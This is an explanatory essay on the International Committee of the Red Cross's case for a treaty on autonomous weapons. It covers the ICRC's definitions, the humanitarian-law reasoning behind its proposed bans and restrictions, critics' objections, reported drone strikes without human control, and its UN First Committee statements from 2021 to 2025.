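# The Red Cross on autonomous weapons: its UN First Committee statements, its 2021 position and its appeals with the UN Secretary-General

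## What is an autonomous weapon, and why does the Red Cross have a say in its regulation?

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Some, such as the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, have been in service for decades. Armed forces are now developing more mobile kinds that could attack a wider range of targets. Since 2014, governments have been discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own international rules.

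The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that assists victims of armed conflict and promotes the law that protects them. It has been among the most persistent advocates of rules on autonomous weapons. It first publicly raised concerns in 2011 and has asked states to agree on limits since 2015. In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended a binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, and in October 2023 it joined the UN Secretary-General in asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

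### The definition and its boundaries

The definition above is the ICRC's, and many states use a similar one. The fullest version is in the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or an electromagnetic signal in the surroundings. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, which is a generalised set of readings that represents a type of target. A profile might consist of the shape and infrared signature of a certain military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes.

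A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. An operator might launch one towards a region where the enemy probably has air-defence radars. When its receiver picks up a signal that fits the target profile, the munition dives on the source. The operator knows what kind of object it will attack, but not which radar it will hit, or exactly where and when.

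This gap in the user's knowledge is the ICRC's main concern. According to its 2021 paper, the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the organisation, asks how the person who activates the weapon can know that the shape that triggers it will be a military vehicle and not a civilian car. He also asks who will be standing next to it, even if it is a military vehicle.

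The 2021 paper also contains a quick test for borderline cases, which is to ask whether a person chooses the specific target. Several weapons already in use fall inside the definition on that test, at least in some of their modes:

- rapid-fire guns and missiles that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds;
- "active protection" systems, which do the same job for a tank;
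- some loitering munitions, mainly for use against radars and vehicles;
- mines, which the ICRC treats as crude autonomous weapons because the victim's weight or proximity sets them off.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A simple fuse can be enough, as in a mine, which contains no computer. Machine learning still matters to the ICRC because it can make a weapon's behaviour much harder to understand and predict.

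The same test excludes much sophisticated technology. A remotely piloted drone may fly and navigate by itself, but as the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* explains, human operators still select its targets and fire its weapons. A missile that locks on to the particular aircraft a pilot chose is also excluded. So is decision-support software, which helps people decide what to attack and sometimes relies on AI. This last exclusion is large in practice. If a computer proposes a target and an officer approves it, the weapon used is outside the definition, even if the computer did most of the searching. The ICRC has addressed such software separately.

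Remote-controlled "sentry guns" at certain borders and military bases already pick out human targets by themselves, but as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each use of force. Without that requirement, the guns would be autonomous weapons. The ICRC pointed out that removing the requirement might take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

Militaries have practical reasons to use autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can react faster than an operator, and it keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link that a remote-controlled drone depends on. It can close off an area without soldiers to watch it, and one crew can launch many more of them at once. So far, armed forces have mostly used such weapons within narrow limits. According to the ICRC's later paper, the typical targets are missiles, radars and warships, most of the weapons operate only where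 there are no civilians, and almost all have an operator who supervises them and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no other autonomous weapon in use against people, but it saw growing military interest in using autonomous weapons over wider areas, for longer and against more kinds of target.

### The rules of war that the argument uses

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to a conflict may fight, and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Much of it is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Apart from the special treaties on mines, none of this law mentions autonomous weapons by name, but its general rules still apply to them, as the parties to the 1980 Convention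 on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reaffirmed in 2019. The disagreement is over what those rules require and whether they are enough.

Under the basic rule of **distinction**, parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on their intentions. In an example from the ICRC's paper, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal profit remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses protection during the theft.

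A combatant can also stop being a lawful target within seconds. A soldier who is wounded, sick, captured or surrendering is **hors de combat** ("out of the fight"), and attacking that soldier is unlawful.

Under the law, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a **military objective by nature**. Other objects qualify only temporarily, for example a hill because of where it is, a hotel because troops are sleeping in it, or a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it. The hotel becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave. This distinction is important to the ICRC's proposals because a sensor can recognise a tank far more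 easily than it can determine what a hotel is currently being used for.

Even an attack on a legitimate target may be unlawful. The rule of **proportionality** prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Indirect harm also counts if it is reasonably foreseeable, for instance when damage to a power station cuts off a hospital's electricity. Because the rule concerns expected harm and advantage rather than actual results, someone has to weigh them before the attack, for a particular place and time.

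**Precautions** are the practical steps that go with these duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack, even one already under way, once they see that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

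Finally, international humanitarian law bans **indiscriminate weapons**, meaning those that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as that law requires. This rule applies to the weapon itself, in its normal or expected use. A separate rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which a careless commander can carry out with a lawful weapon.

All of these duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I assigns several of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that nobody can hand the legal judgement over to a machine. The ICRC argues for new rules because the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge, when activating it, every strike that might follow, whereas a person firing an ordinary weapon can judge a known target at a known moment.

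### Where the ICRC gets its say

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is an unusual body to be proposing treaties. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it is an association in Swiss civil law with between 15 and 25 members, all Swiss citizens chosen by the existing members. The same statutes give it the task of spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing "any development thereof". Because the ICRC can amend its own statutes, a better foundation for this task is the statutes of the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which contain the same words and which the ICRC (2017) cites as the source of its role. These were adopted by an international conference in which the states parties to the Geneva Conventions take part, so governments helped give the ICRC the task of preparing new law, though only states can make it.

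It has been doing so since 1864, when governments adopted the first Geneva Convention on its initiative. It gained a place at the United Nations much later, on 16 October 1990, when the General Assembly invited it to take part in the Assembly's sessions and work as an observer. The resolution was sponsored by 138 member states and passed without a vote. According to the ICRC (1990), no non-governmental institution had received this status before. Italy, which presented the resolution, stressed that it should not set a precedent, and India, Pakistan and the United States agreed.

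As an observer, the ICRC can attend meetings, see documents and speak in the Assembly and its committees. It cannot vote, because Assembly decisions depend on a majority of the "members present and voting", in the words of a UN legal opinion, and the ICRC is not a member. It therefore has to persuade states, and earlier weapons treaties give some idea of how it does this. Dörmann and Maresca (2004), two ICRC lawyers who took part in the negotiations, describe a routine of expert meetings, background papers and comments on states' drafts in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution*.

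Blinding lasers are the clearest example. The ICRC held four expert meetings on battlefield lasers between 1989 and 1991, and in 1994 it proposed a new protocol on them in a report to government experts. In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had fielded them, and the ICRC often cites the case as proof that states can ban a weapon before it does any harm.

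A ban on anti-personnel mines took longer, and by then the harm was plain. The ICRC had voiced concern about mines as early as 1956. Civilian casualties rose sharply in the late 1980s, and in 1993 the ICRC brought together specialists from armed forces, industry, medicine and aid agencies to look for remedies. In December 1995 it launched a public campaign, which was new for the organisation, with twelve print advertisements and four television commercials in space donated by media companies. It also commissioned a study of whether mines were militarily useful, which Dörmann and Maresca considered particularly effective in starting discussion among soldiers. A treaty banning anti-personnel mines followed in 1997. The ICRC believes that its campaign had a major influence on that outcome, but its share of the credit is hard to determine because the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and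 the Canadian government were also pushing for a ban.

### A forum that votes and a forum that needs consensus

The ICRC makes its case on autonomous weapons mainly in two places, which work very differently.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in New York, deals with disarmament and international security. It is one of six main committees, and every UN member state has a seat on each. The committees do most of their work between mid-September and December, according to a handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. According to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*, a session has three stages: a general debate, discussions by theme, and action on draft resolutions. The ICRC can speak in the debates. The states then vote on the drafts, and those that pass go to the full Assembly. In 2018 the committee sent on 68 draft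 resolutions and decisions (UN News, 2018).

A resolution needs only a majority to pass, so no single government can stop it. Old Dominion University's *First Committee (Disarmament & International Security)*, a guide for students, describes these resolutions as politically and morally binding but not legally binding. They can ask states to act, and the votes on them show how many governments support a proposal and which ones do not.

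The CCW, whose parties meet in Geneva, consists of a framework convention and protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would legally bind every state that accepted it, and a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, has been considering the subject for years. But the CCW works by consensus, so one party's formal objection can block a protocol that all the others want.

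The mines negotiations showed how this can weaken a proposal. When the CCW's parties met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen their protocol on mines, about forty governments supported a complete ban. As Dörmann and Maresca recount, the parties agreed only on tighter restrictions, such as a requirement for self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanisms, and allowed states to delay meeting that requirement for up to nine years. Canada then invited the governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa, and they negotiated one outside the CCW in little more than a year. 123 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

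Leaving the CCW avoided the veto, but the states that had been unwilling to go further still did not join. The ICRC acknowledges that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. A consensus forum at least offers a chance of rules that those powers accept. The ICRC has not insisted on either route for autonomous weapons. Davison's explainer allows for a new CCW protocol "or another legally binding instrument".

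## What did the ICRC recommend in May 2021, and does its reasoning hold?

On 12 May 2021 Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, told diplomats at an online briefing that states should adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Until then the ICRC had left open whether the limits it sought should be law, policy standards or shared practices. In his speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer said the ICRC was now "convinced" that the limits should be law. The ICRC also specified which weapons the law should ban.

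### Two bans and four kinds of restriction

The background paper that the ICRC released with the speech recommends two prohibitions:

- on unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons".

Both bans cover use as well as design. The ban on targeting people would apply to an anti-tank weapon if a commander set it to attack soldiers. The ban on unpredictable weapons would apply to a weapon that is predictable at sea if it were used in a crowded city, where it is not.

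All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, within four kinds of limit:

- on targets, for example only military objectives by nature;
- on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale the weapon operates;
- on the situation, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- on human supervision, so that an operator can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The ICRC's later position paper, published in October 2025 and reissued that December with a summary, keeps this structure but is stricter in places. In 2021, restricting targets to military objectives by nature and excluding places with civilians were only examples of possible limits. The later paper requires both. It is somewhat less strict about supervision. Operators must be able to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or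 disable itself.

### Why ban unpredictable weapons?

Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, because its user does not know exactly what it will hit. The first ban the ICRC recommended is meant for more extreme cases, such as a weapon whose users cannot reasonably anticipate what might trigger it.

The ICRC starts from the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. A user who does not know what will trigger a weapon cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. Such a weapon is therefore already illegal, and a treaty would help clarify which weapons the ban covers. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful strike if nobody can explain why the weapon struck a particular person.

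The later paper explains the causes in more detail. Machine-learning software may produce outputs in ways that neither the user nor the lawyers reviewing the weapon can follow, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". If the software keeps learning after launch, the weapon may strike in circumstances that nobody foresaw. The original legal review no longer covers it, so the state has to carry out a new one. Drone swarms may also behave in ways that emerge only when many drones interact. Their commander would have to rely on probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct a weapon or limit its effects.

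Even a simple weapon can be unpredictable when darkness, bad weather or enemy deception affects its sensors. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs. A commander who uses one has to know whether it relies on GPS or a laser, because the enemy can fake a GPS signal or block a laser with smoke.

In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected the debate to turn to how much unpredictability is too much if states took up the proposals. The ICRC's answer in 2025 was that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", including the risk of error or malfunction. This is not a measurable threshold, but the law of war has many such standards, including "excessive" civilian harm, which nobody has quantified.

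The scope of the ban is a bigger problem. The later paper lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. This is convincing for software that keeps learning after launch, but less so for an image-recognition program that its makers froze and then tested at length, even though such a program can still be opaque. Armed forces will want to know whether the ban covers every drone that uses such a program, and the word "likely" leaves that unclear.

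### Judging every strike in advance

The rest of the ICRC's case also applies to weapons that work as their makers intended. Activating an autonomous weapon is the last point at which people can be sure of judging whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike that might follow will be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever and whenever it happens while the weapon is active. This conclusion depends on treating each strike as an attack that begins at activation. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and whether several strikes count as one.

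The difficulty of this judgement depends mainly on the target. Suppose a navy activates a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a certain type of enemy submarine. A submarine of that type will still be a military objective when the weapon strikes, and a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile. Civilians may also be absent if the area is far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. The possible strikes are so similar that the user can judge them all at once.

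Now suppose an army sets the weapon to attack a model of utility truck that enemy soldiers have borrowed. Each truck is a lawful target only while the soldiers are using it, so one that qualified at activation may be a civilian object again an hour later. Civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving the same model, and the sensor will detect the same shape. To judge every possible strike, the user would need to know who would be using each truck in the area for as long as the weapon was active. If the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, activating the weapon would be an indiscriminate attack.

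Autonomous weapons that target people are the hardest case, because a person's legal protection can change within seconds and may depend on intentions that no sensor can measure.

The four kinds of restriction reduce the number of outcomes the user has to consider. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature helps because these keep their status. A short operation in a small area leaves less time and space for circumstances to change, and the absence of civilians removes most of the difficulty in judging proportionality. Supervision instead lets the attacker call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could carry out the strike and let its operator abort it, the law may require the commander to use the drone.

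### Why ban weapons that target people?

The legal argument for the second ban is that a target profile cannot identify who is protected. Soldiers surrender in many ways, and there is no agreed signal. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, whereas Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one who is about to shoot. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

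The problem is worse when many weapons are used together. The law forbids armed forces to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter. A swarm that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could be expected to strike many of them again. The ICRC thinks using such a swarm may violate that rule, depending on the circumstances.

These are strong reasons to expect unlawful strikes, but they do not show that every use would be unlawful. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. A defender could propose a narrow exception, such as a fenced strip of land that civilians have left, but soldiers there might still be wounded or surrender. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, also warned in a November 2019 policy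 note that people found inside such a zone might have to show that they were not targets, whereas the law puts the burden on the attacker.

The ICRC also makes an ethical argument that does not depend on how well the sensors work. According to its 2021 paper, people, unlike machines, have moral agency and responsibility, so a decision to kill requires human deliberation. Without that deliberation, nobody has recognised the dignity of the person who dies. There is also no chance of restraint, since a soldier may decide not to shoot even when shooting would be lawful. The paper calls killing without human deliberation "death by algorithm". In 2018 the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* had already described these concerns as most acute for weapons that target people directly.

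Maurer said most people could agree that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies. But the 2021 paper concedes that people who share this view do not always say what it should rule out. It could rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people.

The ICRC's examples of military objectives by nature include tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships, which usually carry people. Under its proposals, an autonomous weapon could not attack a soldier on foot but could attack a tank and kill the crew. Partly for this reason, Article 36 supported a ban on targeting people but considered it too narrow by itself. It was responding to positions such as a German army paper of October 2019, which suggested that a ban on certain lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough.

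The legal argument justifies treating weapons that target people differently from those that target tanks, because a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant and its status is more stable. The ethical argument justifies this less well, because a machine process also triggers the strike that kills a tank's crew. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, and relies on the four kinds of restriction to address them in weapons it does not recommend banning. Those restrictions would reduce the risk to civilians, but most would do little to protect a tank crew.

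### The argument from landmines and blinding lasers

Earlier treaties support the ICRC by showing that states can protect people from a technology without giving it up altogether. The 1997 treaty bans mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines, and the ban on blinding lasers still allows lasers for use against equipment. Past treaties also suggest that a weapon is easiest to ban before armies have it. As examples, the ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced certain exploding bullets.

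The ICRC has also cited mines in reply to the complaint that there is too little evidence of harm from autonomous weapons. Its statement *Autonomous weapons*, prepared for a March 2022 meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, says that the harm from weapons set off by their victims is well documented. Newer autonomous weapons share that mechanism with mines, but a mine can stay armed for years, while most other autonomous weapons operate in that mode only briefly. The comparison therefore fits best for weapons that would roam for long periods without supervision.

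The ban on blinding lasers is a less exact parallel because it concerned a specific device, whereas autonomy is a function that armed forces can add to weapons they already own. This makes a ban more urgent, but probably also harder to verify.

Brian Cox, a former US Army lawyer who taught at Cornell Law School, rejects the treaties on mines and cluster munitions as precedents. They had 164 and 110 parties when Cox (2021) wrote *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating*, but he considers both failures because they do not bind the states that stayed out. He thinks only consensus in the CCW will produce limits that armies observe. In his view, the ICRC starts from the aim of limiting the effects of war, while the states' negotiators start from military necessity. The negotiators may see a more lethal weapon that keeps their own troops further from danger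 as reasonable.

Cox is right that states outside a treaty remain free to use the weapon. But he judges the mine treaty by whether it outlawed mines everywhere, and the ICRC points to a vast fall in the number of mine victims since states adopted it. He also took Maurer's public announcement as a sign that the ICRC was preparing to bypass the CCW. But in the speech, Maurer asked states to act at the CCW's meetings, among other places.

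### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia, among others, oppose a new binding instrument because they think existing law is sufficient. The host of the blog that published Cox's essay expands on this argument in an introduction to it, saying that special rules are unnecessary if an autonomous weapon meets the requirements of distinction and proportionality at least as well as an ordinary one. The host adds that rules for a particular technology go out of date, and that soldiers might lose respect for the law as a whole if the weapons later proved better at protecting civilians but were still illegal.

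The ICRC agrees with part of this. It believes that existing law prohibits some autonomous weapons, and that rigorous legal reviews should lead states to many of the limits it recommends. But states disagree about what the law requires of these weapons, so they may reach different conclusions in their reviews, and a treaty would give them a common answer. In its 2022 statement, the ICRC doubted that political commitments could do the same, asking whether they would be precise enough to stop a state from developing weapons that others consider illegal, and whether states would trust one another to keep them. The worry about outdated rules has limited force, because the proposals define the weapons by what they do, and even a simple mine fits the definition.

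Some scholars take a middle position. Abbas (2020) argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems under Existing Norms of International Humanitarian Law* that existing rules are enough for some weapons but fully autonomous ones need new rules. He considered a blanket ban premature.

Another objection is that machines might obey the law better than people do. Conroy (2024), a panelist at that year's International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, described the claim that autonomous weapons will be more precise and will assess a situation faster and more accurately. The ICRC replies that a person uses the weapon in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who choose specific targets and people who activate a weapon without knowing what it will strike. The second group has less information, so the ICRC concludes that autonomy weakens precision.

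That argument is a good answer to anyone who imagines the machine as a more careful soldier. It is weaker as a prediction about casualties, because the ICRC offers reasoning rather than data. A tired soldier with a poor view may choose a specific target and still get it wrong, and a good sensor could sometimes do better. But the ICRC's proposals would allow armed forces to use such sensors to help a person choose the target, so the objection applies only where a person could not be involved, for example because of jamming or a lack of time.

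Campaigners welcomed the position. Human Rights Watch (2021) described it as a call to ban fully autonomous weapons, which overstates it, since the ICRC would allow many of them under restrictions. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 mainly liked the combination of bans and regulations. It saw a similar structure in an opinion from the French defence ministry's ethics committee, and hoped this would help governments that had been talking past each other for years.

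### Have autonomous weapons already targeted people?

In 2021 the ICRC based its case for the second proposed ban, on using autonomous weapons against people, partly on current practice. It knew of no such weapons in use apart from mines, so armies would have little to give up.

A March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts on Libya seemed to contradict this. It described fighting a year earlier in which drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating forces. The panel said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Its wording does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone without an operator's involvement, though Article 36 took the report as a clear sign that such technology was coming into use. The ICRC's later paper cites the report as evidence of a trend towards wider use, but still states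 that armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people.

A more direct account appeared in June 2026 in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, described a test from about two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) adds that the drones were meant to attack any target in a given area, and that piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

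If this account is accurate, the drones were anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and drones instructed to attack any target in an area would hardly have spared the wounded. But the account comes from one person in the industry, who inferred the cause of death from what the piloted drones found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. A Ukrainian commander cited by InternetUA said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

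There is physical evidence for a second case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software picked out propane tanks as the target. The drone missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby (Staples, 2026, *The AI drone that killed on its own*). Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna, so no operator could have intervened. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia caused without a human in the loop.

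*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cites both cases as reasons for a treaty, but they support different parts of the ICRC's proposals. The Russian drone was targeting objects, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered it. The ICRC's proposed restrictions would have covered it, because a propane tank is not a military objective by nature, civilians were nearby and nobody was supervising the drone.

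In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that humanity was "dangerously close" to crossing a moral red line on autonomous targeting, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The phrase implies that they thought no one had crossed it yet. The ICRC's legal and ethical objections hold even if someone had. Its argument from current practice is weaker if the Ukrainian test took place as Kokhanovskyy described it, because states can then no longer ban these weapons before their first use, as they did with blinding lasers.

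## What has the ICRC told the First Committee since 2013?

The ICRC addresses the First Committee every year on all the weapons that concern it. In 2014 one priority was the shelling and bombing of towns. In a press release before that October's speech, the ICRC asked parties to conflicts not to use explosive weapons with a wide impact area in densely populated places. The release does not mention autonomous weapons, though the speech may have.

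The ICRC did not decide until May 2021 that limits on autonomous weapons should be law. It asked the First Committee's members for binding rules in every October speech from 2021 to 2025, but the details varied a good deal.

| Date of speech | Request on autonomous weapons | New in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2021 | Adopt binding rules, with two prohibitions and strict regulation of the rest | The position of May 2021 |
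| 12 October 2022 | Take immediate steps towards treaty negotiations | A report of growing support among states |
| 11 October 2023 | Negotiate a binding instrument | The list of restrictions, and the joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General |
| 17 October 2024 | Conclude a binding instrument by 2026 | The deadline, and a role for the General Assembly |
| 17 October 2025 | Move quickly to negotiate a binding instrument | Nothing of substance in the speech; more in a working paper |

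### The new position reaches New York

The ICRC's *Statement at 76th United Nations General Assembly, First Committee General debate* (2021) was its first in this forum after the change of position. The ICRC said it was "gravely concerned" about the unconstrained development of autonomous weapons, because sensors and software were in effect replacing human decisions about life and death. It saw risks for civilians and combatants hors de combat, difficulties in complying with IHL, and an ethical problem. It said armed forces still made relatively limited use of these weapons, but the trend was towards wider use with less human supervision, including in cities. It also described growing interest in letting machine-learning software select and strike targets.

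The ICRC then recommended new, legally binding rules to keep sufficient human control and judgement in the use of force. It said states should prohibit unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons and strictly regulate all others. The ICRC's background paper of May 2021 had listed four kinds of restriction for those other weapons, but the speech mentioned only strict limits "yet to be established".

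The ICRC also told delegates that armed forces could still use autonomous weapons within those limits. They could also use AI for other purposes, including decision-support systems that help people determine whom or what to attack, and when. The ICRC added that such tools should improve human decision-making, not replace or weaken it. This part of the speech corrected a possible misunderstanding, since Human Rights Watch had described the May position as a call to ban fully autonomous weapons altogether.

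In 2021, the ICRC referred First Committee delegates to the CCW review conference, due in Geneva two months later, and called it "a decisive moment". It did not ask the Committee itself to do anything about autonomous weapons.

### From a request for rules to a deadline

By 2022 there were still no negotiations. Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms and conduct of hostilities unit in the ICRC's legal division, gave that year's speech and has given each one since. In the ICRC's *In these times of heightened international tension, shared humanitarian values* (2022), he only outlined the previous year's recommendation, as a ban on "certain types" of autonomous weapon and strict regulation of the rest. The ICRC had asked states in 2021 to adopt rules, but Gisel made the more modest request that they take steps that would "pave the way towards treaty negotiations". He was encouraged that more and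 more states considered such limits necessary and feasible.

Gisel also cited the St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets to argue that the developers of military technology should not be the only ones to decide its limits. He warned that interest in machine learning raised the prospect of weapons that are "unpredictable by design".

Gisel gave the Committee his fullest account of the ICRC's position in *The international community must restore the vision of disarmament* (2023), a speech he delivered the week after the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General issued their joint appeal. Among unpredictable weapons, the ICRC was particularly worried about those, including swarms, whose machine-learning software writes its own rules and might change how it works over time. Gisel objected to weapons that target people on both moral and legal grounds.

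He then listed the four kinds of restriction that the 2021 speech had left out. The ICRC's First Committee speeches did not explain what "strictly regulating" meant until 2023.

Gisel acknowledged that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had set out a non-binding structure of prohibitions and restrictions. He thought it could form the basis for new rules, but said states had to go beyond "merely recalling existing legal frameworks". The United States and Russia, among others, disagree and hold that existing law is enough. Gisel included every major element of the joint appeal except its deadline.

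The ICRC's *Let us remember that disarmament saves lives, curbs arms race* (2024) added the deadline a year later, when Gisel repeated the appeal to conclude negotiations by 2026. He named both prohibitions again and also urged states to develop the Group's rolling text (the chair's successive drafts of elements for a possible instrument) into the basis of a treaty.

The ICRC's view of New York's role had also changed. Gisel supported the Secretary-General's suggestion that the General Assembly hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons. The Assembly includes almost every state and can discuss a wide range of subjects, so it could take up questions that the Group in Geneva had not concentrated on. He said states should use "every available avenue". In 2021, Brian Cox, the former US Army lawyer, had suspected that the ICRC was preparing to bypass the CCW. Three years later, the ICRC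 was presenting the Assembly as a way to "support and accelerate" the work in Geneva. That is not a bypass, although discussions in a forum without a veto could also help prepare one.

Over the same period the ICRC's description of the battlefield became more urgent. In 2022 Gisel still called the use of autonomous weapons "relatively constrained". In 2024 he said their use was increasing and that states should regulate them before they became ubiquitous. He gave no figures or examples, so the speech alone is weak evidence that armed forces had already loosened the constraints.

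### One subject among many

Autonomous weapons have never been the main topic of these speeches. In 2021 the ICRC gave them six paragraphs, compared with nine for nuclear weapons, and also spoke about cyber operations, mines, cluster munitions, arms transfers and outer space. In 2022 Gisel said the need to strengthen disarmament was most urgent for nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons received about as much attention as nuclear ones only in 2023, just after the joint appeal.

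From 2024 they also shared the time for new technology with decision-support software. In 2021 the ICRC had mentioned this software mainly as an example of what its proposals would allow. In 2024 Gisel dwelt on the dangers:

- people find it hard to predict or understand why an AI system produces a given output;
- good data is scarce in conflict zones;
- people tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

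He asked armed forces to use such software only to support human decisions, and only within legal and policy frameworks that respect IHL. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not deal with these dangers, because the ICRC's definition excludes such software.

### What the 2025 speech left to the working paper

On 17 October 2025 Gisel gave autonomous weapons one sentence. In the ICRC's *UN General Assembly 80th session*, he made four main requests of states:

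- turn existing commitments into practice, for example on explosive weapons in towns;
- make progress on nuclear disarmament;
- preserve existing treaties;
- limit the human cost of new technologies.

Autonomous weapons came under the last of these. The ICRC joined "a large and growing number of States" in asking for quick negotiations on a binding instrument that would build on the Group's work. The ICRC's *Statement to the First Committee* (2025), a shorter version in the UN's document library, contains the same request. Neither version includes the two prohibitions or the 2026 deadline, then little more than a year away.

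In its written submission for the same session, *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), the ICRC repeated the appeal for a treaty by 2026 and asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those used against people. This shows that the ICRC had not retreated, although the speech alone could have given that impression. Much of the passage follows the 2024 speech almost word for word, which suggests that the ICRC had moved the detail from the speech to the paper.

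The paper also contains evidence of support that Gisel did not mention. In September 2025, 42 states told the Group of Governmental Experts that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the current rolling text. The ICRC also saw broad support for new law in the General Assembly's informal consultations that May and in the submissions to a report by the Secretary-General. The submissions are weaker evidence than the 42-state statement, since governments that want new rules have more reason to send one.

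Even the twelve-page written paper covers autonomous weapons in only three paragraphs, in one of its eight thematic sections. The section on other military uses of AI is longer. In it, the ICRC accepts that decision-support software may help avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use it properly. Gisel had not mentioned this possible benefit in 2024. The paper does not list the restrictions on permitted autonomous weapons, which are in the ICRC's separate position paper, also published that October.

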